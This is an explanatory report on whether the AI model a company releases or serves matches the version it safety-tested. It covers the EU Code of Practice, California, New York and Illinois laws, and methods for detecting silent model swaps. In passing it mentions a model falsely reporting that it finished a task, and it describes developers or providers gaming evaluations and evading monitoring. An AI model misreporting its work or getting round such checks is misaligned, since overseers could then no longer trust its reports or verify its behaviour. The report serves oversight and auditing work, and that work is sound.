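The uncertainty probably did not affect the safeguards. The two long tasks concern known weapons, and Anthropic already assumes that its models can help people with basic training make those, so it applies the corresponding protections whether a model scores 0.79 or 0.81. It is less clear whether the model reaches the threshold for novel weapons, but the automated tests designed for that threshold used the final snapshot.

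The experts' ratings also inform that decision, and most of them were based on the earlier snapshot. But the experts disagreed by more than successive checkpoints would normally differ, and naming the exact snapshot would not have resolved that disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists rated the model's help a 3, meaning it was comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0.

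Anthropic could support the word "representative" with fairly little effort by running the earlier helpful-only snapshot and the final model on a test that neither refuses, such as the RNA task, and publishing both scores. If the scores matched, readers would have some reason to think the experts had worked with a model about as capable as the released one.

Readers may also need to know which version of the test was used. Anthropic had recently updated the troubleshooting test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and it reported both sets of scores. If it had reported the old score for one model and the new score for the other, readers might have mistaken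 a change in the test for a change in the model.

Item 1(ii) matters because a precisely labelled score is of little use if nobody knows what it implies. Mowshowitz made this complaint about the biology results for Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted Anthropic to explain what kind of higher score would have changed its decision.

A developer can name model versions without publishing dangerous information. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

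The other standard, AEF-1, is for outside evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio. SecureBio helped to write the standard and has explained how it applies the main parts:

- *Access*: it tests snapshots as close as possible to the deployed configuration, including the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training.
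- *Conflicts of interest*: it discloses its funding and accepts none that depends on the results.
- *Independence*: it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis in its public reports.
- *Methods and results*: it discloses which configurations it could use and for how long, and how any shortage of access affected its judgement.
- *Sensitive information*: developers may point out confidential business information for removal, but they cannot use this to hide unfavourable results.

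SecureBio accepts a snapshot close to the final checkpoint, which suits the way developers work because testing can start before the final one is ready. It also discloses what it received, so readers can judge how much the difference matters.

SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares. If a later checkpoint improves only on the shared questions, the developer may have trained it on them, deliberately or not. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores on its private tests, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular tasks.

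An evaluator can follow all these practices and still not know how its results relate to the released model. For example, SecureBio can report that it tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, but it depends on OpenAI to explain how the released model differs from them.

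## Rules on when a changed model must be tested again

Until recently, developers alone decided whether a change to a tested model called for new tests. The European Union and three American states now have rules on this, though the state laws mostly require developers to publish information. Under all four sets of rules, the developer still makes the initial judgment about whether a change is large enough to matter.

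### What counts as a material change in the EU

The most detailed rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers the most advanced models and what EU law calls systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers that sign the Code must always assess four of these risks: loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

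Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. In it, the signatory justifies why the model's risks are acceptable, explains its safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

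- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
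- New findings or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The second example covers much of the deployed system as well as the weights. Larkspur could need a new assessment if it connected an unchanged model to a customer's files. But the Code does not define "materially", so Larkspur would have to judge whether the effect was large enough.

The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report after an incident or a new research finding. But if it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before customers get the changed version.

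In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them (partly by testing the model), decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Larkspur could keep an old biology result after an update that affected only the model's work with spreadsheets, provided it could defend that choice.

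The Code is therefore closer to the equivalence norm than to the identity norm. It treats versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model, and the safety margin it requires must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment".

Two further duties could catch changes that nobody thought material when they were made. Signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of training compute. For their most capable models, they must also repeat the full assessment and update the report at least every six months. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

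The AI Office does not have to approve a change in advance, but it receives an updated report within five business days of the developer's final sign-off. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2.2 of the Code sets out how a developer can rely on an earlier model's assessment. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

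- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

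Larkspur's checkpoint B scored 41 on the biology test and A scored 40, a difference within the test's normal variation. If A were a safe reference model, B would meet the second condition on this test. If B had scored 48, it would probably have failed, even though 48 is well below the danger threshold of 60, because the condition concerns risk relative to the earlier model.

The third condition matters most for refusals and honesty, which capability benchmarks do not measure. But it depends on what the developer knows, and a company that never tested B for deception would not know of any difference from A in that respect. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a wider safety margin when information is missing.

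A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full assessment, its risks were acceptable and the AI Office has its report. A model released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can also serve without completing that process. In both cases the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Allowing older models saves work, but some comparisons may then start from a model that was never assessed to the Code's standard.

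If a model qualifies for a systemic risk, its developer does not have to arrange outside testing for that risk before release or give independent researchers free access to the model for that risk afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

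Models that do not qualify need more time for testing. Appendix 3.4 requires that testers, whether outside evaluators or the developer's own staff, have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. It does not specify whether the period starts again if the developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through.

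### Who has to follow the Code

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, though the Commission notes that new signatures may take time to appear.

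Companies that have not signed the Code must still obey the AI Act, the EU law behind it. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not specify when a changed model needs another evaluation, so the Code's wording matters. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Developers that have not signed must show compliance another way.

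These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. In late 2026, the office can therefore enforce them only for the newer models.

Enforcement will depend on whether the AI Office has enough experts to question a developer's judgement that a change was immaterial. The chapter's lead drafters raised this concern when the Code came out. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's training-compute threshold for presuming systemic risk. They also recommended revising the chapter regularly,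 for example every two years.

### "Substantially modified" models in three American states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of one they already offer. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

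Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow its own safety framework, which describes how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could choose a five-point gain on any dangerous-capability test as its threshold, while another could count only models built on a new pretraining run. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on modified models, but they do not have to explain how they decide which models qualify.

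California also does not expressly require a large developer to run its assessments on the version it deploys, or to name the version it tested, which the STREAM reporting standard would require. A developer that presented an old checkpoint's results as those of the new model might still violate SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and OpenAI's belief that its near-final checkpoints were representative might well meet that standard.

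Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General make rules about the law's definitions. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025). Clarifying the law's terms may therefore take a new law or a court case.

New York copied much of California's approach. Its original RAISE Act did not require transparency reports, but the amended law requires them for new and substantially modified models, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. As in California, developers describe in their frameworks when a model has changed enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

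The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California, New York has given a regulator the power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that has this power. The office could presumably define "substantially modified" without waiting for the legislature.

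Illinois uses the same phrase in SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so they may be due in 2027, a year before large developers need the frameworks that govern the reports' risk assessments.

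Illinois's audits could make it harder for a developer to ignore a definition it wrote itself. Under that earlier text, an independent auditor checks each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, and describes any material departures. The auditor could find that Larkspur had skipped a report its framework required. But if Larkspur had written a very narrow definition and followed it, the auditor might have nothing to criticise.

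Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together form a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. If so, what counts as "substantially modified" nationwide depends largely on what each developer writes in its framework.

### Two proposals for sharper rules

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each leading to a different duty. The strictest is the capability trigger, which requires a full re-evaluation. It applies if an update moves benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives the model a new dangerous ability.

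A drift trigger covers broader changes in behaviour. The developer or someone else would give the model the same large set of prompts at intervals and compare its answers statistically. For example, the answers might shift in meaning or follow a required format less reliably. If the difference exceeded a set limit, the developer would have to update its documentation.

A component trigger would apply whenever the developer changed part of the deployed system other than the weights, such as the system prompt, filters, tools, routing or inference budget. The developer would have to record and disclose the change within a fixed period, even if no one had measured an effect. The trigger would have applied to Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers, which had looked harmless in the company's tests.

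Abraham and Bucknall don't set exact thresholds. Someone would still have to choose which behaviours to measure and how much change to allow, which they acknowledge are value judgements. Their proposal also works better for models that a developer serves itself than for open-weight models, which anyone can modify after downloading.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get fresh authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device, including AI software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. It can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

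Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, a plan for changing the software has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then gives a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, including the results each new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

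For example, the plan for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a reserved set of scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version found only 93%, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would probably have to apply again, because the device would have a new purpose.

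This system lets a regulator examine the manufacturer's update method once instead of every update. It also commits the manufacturer to a pass mark before anyone knows how the new version will score, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. A general-purpose model is harder to fit into such a plan because it has many uses, and training for one task can change its behaviour in others. Plans would probably work best for routine changes whose effects a developer can test quickly, such as compressing the weights or tightening a filter, and less well for a new method of reinforcement learning.

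AI developers also have no equivalent of the FDA to approve such a plan. The closest provision in the European Commission's Code requires developers to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This gives the AI Office some warning of later changes, but it does not authorise them or set a standard they must meet.

### One update under every rule

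Suppose Larkspur updates its released model in June 2028, when all three state laws are fully in force and the rules are otherwise unchanged. It trains the model for another week on spreadsheet work and adds a tool that runs code on the customer's computer. Larkspur has signed the EU Code and is large enough for every duty to apply.

The original model scored 30 on the hacking test, where the danger threshold is 50. The extra training raises the score to 31, and the new tool raises it to 41. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 92% to 85%. Suppose also that a regulator had approved an FDA-style plan for the original model. The plan allows up to two weeks of training on office tasks if the hacking score stays below 35 and the refusal rate stays at 90% or above.

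| Rule or proposal | What Larkspur must do |
|---|---|
| EU Code | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before release |
| California | Publish a transparency report by the release date if its own framework counts the update as substantial |
| New York | The same as in California, unless the state's new office has set a stricter definition |
| Illinois | The same as in California, with a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework |
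| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | Disclose the new tool, and probably re-evaluate the model fully and update its documentation |
| FDA-style plan | Restore the refusal rate before releasing the extra training, and apply separately for the tool |

The EU result follows from Larkspur's safety margin, which allowed for a gain of 10 points after testing. The hacking score rose by 11, so the justification in Larkspur's original report no longer holds. The full assessment might still find the update acceptable, because adding 7.8 points for measurement error to the score of 41 gives 48.8, just below the threshold. Larkspur would also need outside evaluators to test for cyberattack risk, because the updated model is no longer similarly safe in that respect. If the evaluators took the suggested 20 business days, the update would reach customers about four weeks later.

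Without the tool, the hacking score would be well within Larkspur's allowance. Larkspur would still have to consider whether the fall in refusals undermined its case on weapons, since people could get harmful help more often. If separate filters blocked those answers, it could reasonably conclude that the change was immaterial.

In the three states, the result depends on what Larkspur wrote in its framework. The update would qualify if Larkspur had promised to report any gain of five points on a dangerous-capability test, but the company might have no obligation if it had promised to report only new pretraining runs. The laws also define a frontier model by how a developer trained it, so Larkspur could argue that adding a tool changes the product without modifying the model, even though the tool caused almost all of the increase in hacking ability.

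Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger would clearly apply, since it explicitly lists tool access. Their capability trigger would very probably apply too, unless its thresholds were set higher than an 11-point gain in hacking and a seven-point fall in refusals.

### Gaming and false alarms

Abraham and Bucknall accept that companies might avoid a fixed trigger for retesting by training their models to keep scores on the official tests steady while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest replacing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, as SecureBio already does for biology. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

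A developer could also divide one large update into several small ones, each below the threshold. Google's rule of comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment prevents this. The EU's six-monthly reports also limit how long small changes can accumulate, at least for a company's most capable models.

Measurement error makes a good threshold hard to choose. Suppose a regulator requires a full reassessment whenever any of ten test scores rises by at least 3 points, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If an update changed nothing, each test would have about a 14% chance of showing such a rise. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such rise would be about 79%. Raising the threshold to 6 points would cut that to about 16%, but a real gain of 5 points on one test would then fall below that test's threshold nearly two times in three. Running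 each test several times would reduce both false alarms and missed gains, as long as the developer had to report the average instead of choosing which run to report.

A general standard such as the EU's is harder to game with a narrow change in scores, because the developer must consider any reasonable grounds for concern. But it gives an optimistic developer more room to decide that nothing important has changed. A regulator could combine the two approaches for updates by setting numerical triggers that always require a new assessment and keeping the general duty for everything else. The test for similarly safe models already combines benchmark scores with a duty to consider other evidence.

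### Urgent repairs

The other main objection is that retesting delays urgent repairs, such as a filter change to block a new jailbreak. The state laws avoid this problem because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the repair. The developer may also redact details to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity, so it need not reveal the weakness to attackers. The component trigger would not delay repairs either if developers could disclose a change after making it.

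The EU's rule probably allows most urgent repairs, although it looks stricter. A developer must complete a new assessment before making a deliberate change only if it has reason to think the change would undermine its safety case. A filter that blocks more harmful requests would usually strengthen that case. The jailbreak itself might undermine the case, especially if it had led to a serious incident, but the developer would then have a reasonable time to update its report. Restoring a fully assessed earlier version should also be quick, unless it has the same weakness.

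Retraining the weights is harder to treat as a simple repair, because it can fix one fault and cause another. Larkspur could block the jailbreak with a filter immediately and release a retrained model later, after normal testing. An FDA-style plan could authorise this in advance by listing the safeguards Larkspur may tighten at once and the tests it must complete afterwards.

Temporary fixes such as filters don't work for every fault. A filter may not stop a model from falsely reporting that it has finished a task, for example. Regulators could let a developer release a retrained model after a short set of tests, provided the developer completed the full assessment by a fixed date and withdrew the update if it failed. Customers would be using a partly tested model in the meantime, so the exception would make sense only when the fault in the old version was clearly worse than the likely risks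 of the new one.

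## How outsiders could check that the served model is the tested one

Rules on changed models are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell which model it is running. Each response a customer receives comes with a model name, which the provider's own software fills in. None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied lets outsiders check that name against a safety report. For example, OpenAI published safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offered dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI did not state in the system card which dated version produced the results, so an auditor would not know which one to check.

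The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, but the answers are unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often named their family or developer but correctly gave their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt could usually make a model claim to be a different one. Benchmark scores are not much more reliable, because a compressed model often scores about the same as the original. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

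### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, which they can get for an open-weight model by downloading the weights. The auditor then sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to this copy and to the commercial service and collects about ten replies per prompt from each.

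Suppose Larkspur publishes a model's weights and a hosting company sells access to it. An auditor asks for three colours, twice from each source.

| Source | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's copy | red, blue, green | red, blue, yellow |
| Hosting company | red, green, blue | red, green, yellow |

The test counts the positions at which two replies agree. The auditor's two replies agree in two positions, and so do the hosting company's. Across the two sources, the four possible pairs agree in 1.25 positions on average. The test adds the two averages within sources and subtracts twice the average between them:

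*2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5*

If both sources ran the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see whether 1.5 is surprising, the auditor divides the four replies into two pairs in all three possible ways. The real division gives 1.5, and the other two give 0 and −1.5. The real result is the highest, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so the auditor can't conclude anything yet. With 250 replies from each source, a computer can try 1,000 random divisions, and a real result higher than almost all of them would be strong evidence that the models differ.

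The test typically detected the change 77% of the time in trials with models that the team had compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden signal). The team then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, and eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar.

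Gao and colleagues could not tell why an endpoint differed. A failure could come from compression, for example, or from a mistake in how the company's software chose words. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed this and said it had not shared the research with any provider before publication.

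A provider can weaken the test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the replies from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original, the test did no better than chance.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for a provider to recognise. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each one once to the service and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then scores every reply by how unlikely its words are according to the trusted copy, and ranks the service's reply against the copy's 100 replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks for the 100 prompts should spread evenly from lowest to highest. If the ranks bunch together, the models probably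 differ.

This test reliably detected hidden system prompts that made a model ignore its safety training. It was usually better than the older test at detecting 4-bit compression, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models. A provider could therefore save money with mild compression and probably pass either test.

Neither test works directly on a closed model, because outsiders have no trusted copy of it. Newer methods use another service's answers as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies this approach to companies that resell access to models, including Claude and GPT models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to estimate, from the returned text, what share of requests a reseller sends to a different model. Such methods can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the reference comes from the developer's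 own service, they can't show whether the developer has changed the model since testing it.

### Watching one service over time

An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can still check whether a service has changed over time. Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply and checked whether the average probabilities had shifted. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

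The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method's main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported probabilities.

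*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text output. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding errors determine which one appears. The method searches for such prompts by trying random ones three times each. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie.

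Suppose Larkspur's model answers one of these prompts "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A month later, an auditor sends the same prompt ten times and gets the same answer each time. An unchanged model would do this with probability 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Three identical answers would be only weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged model would give them a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore combined three answers to each of five prompts.

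The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes: the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. Hourly monitoring would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, although the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints. They found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method fails when a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

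Both methods detect only changes made after monitoring begins. If Larkspur had swapped the model on launch day, an auditor who started the next morning would see a stable service. An outside evaluator could solve this problem by recording a baseline during testing. METR, for example, could find nearly tied prompts on the checkpoint it receives and send them to the public model at launch.

But such a test would probably raise an alarm for any "near-final" checkpoint, because a single training step can be enough to trigger it. It could show that a developer had broken the identity norm, but not whether the two versions were equally safe. An extra day of training on spreadsheets could look the same to the test as training that had destroyed the model's refusals. An alarm is therefore best used as a reason to rerun the safety tests.

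Providers can also make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. The change may have been unrelated to monitoring, but it made one-token checks more expensive there. A dishonest provider could recognise a strange one-token prompt more easily than the ordinary questions that Zhu and colleagues used.

### Why an unchanged model can look different

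Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the server adds numbers when running the model. A different chip or a software update can also change that order. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two words are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

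*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, although it was set to choose the most probable token every time. An auditor therefore can't expect a service's replies to match those of a trusted copy word for word.

Formatting can also cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the older two-sample test reported a difference in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers restored it, the share of trials with a reported difference fell to 21%.

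An auditor has to decide how much variation to accept. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same models on different chips and with different software, and treated the variation among these honest set-ups as normal. But for one model, a widely used software package differed from the others about as much as a mildly compressed version did. An auditor who counts that package as normal could miss a provider that compresses the model, while one who doesn't could fail an honest provider that uses the package. The researchers left the package out of their main analysis but said that users must decide which differences they accept.

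They also found that most of the randomness disappears if the provider shares the random seed its software uses to pick words. An auditor with the weights can then rerun a conversation and predict more than 98% of the tokens exactly. The few mismatches were enough to detect 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, but for a closed model the developer would have to give the auditor access to a trusted copy.

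### Hashes

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one digit of the file gives a different code. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash during a test and return to that version later. Hashes take very little computation, and the developer of a closed model could include the hash of the tested weights in its system card without publishing the weights.

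A customer would still have to trust the provider to report the hash of the file its servers had actually loaded. A matching hash also doesn't show that the provider's version matches the developer's original weights. Gao and colleagues found that Replicate's Llama 3 70B differed from Meta's weights in 2024. A permanent identifier would only help an auditor find that version again.

A hash of the weights also leaves out most of the deployed system. If xAI had published a hash of Grok's weights in July 2025, the hash would not have changed when outdated instructions led the chatbot to post antisemitic messages. A developer could publish separate hashes for the system prompt and filters, but would have to update them whenever either changed. Hashes also don't show how much a model has changed, because a harmless change to the file format alters the hash as completely as a month of retraining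 does.

### Hardware attestation and mathematical proofs

Hardware attestation lets the customer rely on the chip instead of the provider's word. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a protected area that the provider's other software cannot alter. The hardware computes a measurement, similar to a hash, of the program and weights loaded there and signs it with a secret key. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one published for the tested model.

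Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slowed an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one chip. It cut the rate of output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates. The wait for the first word rose by 9% with one request and by 16% with 64. These figures are from 2025, and the slowdown might be different for a large model spread over many chips.

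Attestation could also link a test score to the public service. Larkspur could run its biology test in the protected area and publish the signed measurement with the score. If the public service later gave the same measurement, customers would know that it was running the same program and weights. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone independent would need to inspect the program to confirm that it did what Larkspur claimed. Attestation would not check any filter or router outside the protected area.

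A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders verify which weights produced an answer without trusting the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated the answer, and anyone can check the proof.

These proofs take far too long for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-weight Llama model. They cite an estimate that at this rate, proofs for a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. To prove a test score, the developer would have to prove every answer, so a test with 200 answers of that length would take about ten years of computing. Faster methods may appear, but a proof would still verify only the calculation, not that the test was well designed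 or that the developer reported every attempt.

### Auditors who can see the records

An auditor inside the company can examine parts of the system that customers never see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff.

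With this access, an auditor could compare the record of what the developer tested with the record of what it released. Larkspur's records might look like this:

| Part of the system | Evaluation record | Release record |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the stored weights | 7f3c | 7f3c |
| Precision when running | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| System prompt | version 12 | version 14 |
| Filters | version 4 | version 4 |
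| Highest effort setting | high | high |

The hashes match because Larkspur compresses the weights only when it loads them onto its servers. The auditor would ask what evidence Larkspur had that the compression and the new prompt were safe. If Larkspur had none, the auditor could read the changes to the prompt and have Larkspur repeat its refusal tests on the 8-bit version.

The records could be wrong, as xAI's public copy of Grok's instructions was. So the auditor should pick some of Larkspur's servers at random, check what they have loaded, and rerun a few conversations with the original seeds.

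Even an accurate audit goes out of date when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when they no longer apply. In Larkspur's case, a finding might lapse as soon as the company replaced version 14 of the prompt. Automated monitoring could catch such changes between full audits, and a major release would trigger a new review.

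The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more of the company's confidential information, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For now, an audit is better at catching mistakes and careless record-keeping than at exposing a company that falsifies its records.

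Developers worry that outsiders could leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting this danger by giving evaluators more access when the risk is higher. For a minor update, they think it might be enough to let evaluators query the model and to tell them little else about it. But evaluators with so little access would have trouble confirming that the update was minor. Sharing the two records would help a great deal and reveal much less than access to the weights would.

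### Permission to run the tests

Terms of service may forbid outsiders from running tests that they are technically able to run. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, six have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere bans it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. A developer has an interest in stopping rivals from using its model to build their own, but a cautious researcher might read such a clause as covering an audit.

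Developers do enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under one of them, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies are direct competitors, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would treat an academic auditor the same way. But an independent group that lost access to a model could no longer monitor it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Brundage and colleagues also want protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice and remain liable for harm they cause.

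Some of these conditions could weaken the protection. A ban on commercial purposes might exclude paid auditors, although Brundage and colleagues expect for-profit firms to do some of the work. Advance notice would give a dishonest provider time to switch to the tested model before the audit began. A safe harbour could avoid this by letting testers notify the provider after collecting the replies but before publishing. The provider could still point out an innocent cause, such as a missing space.
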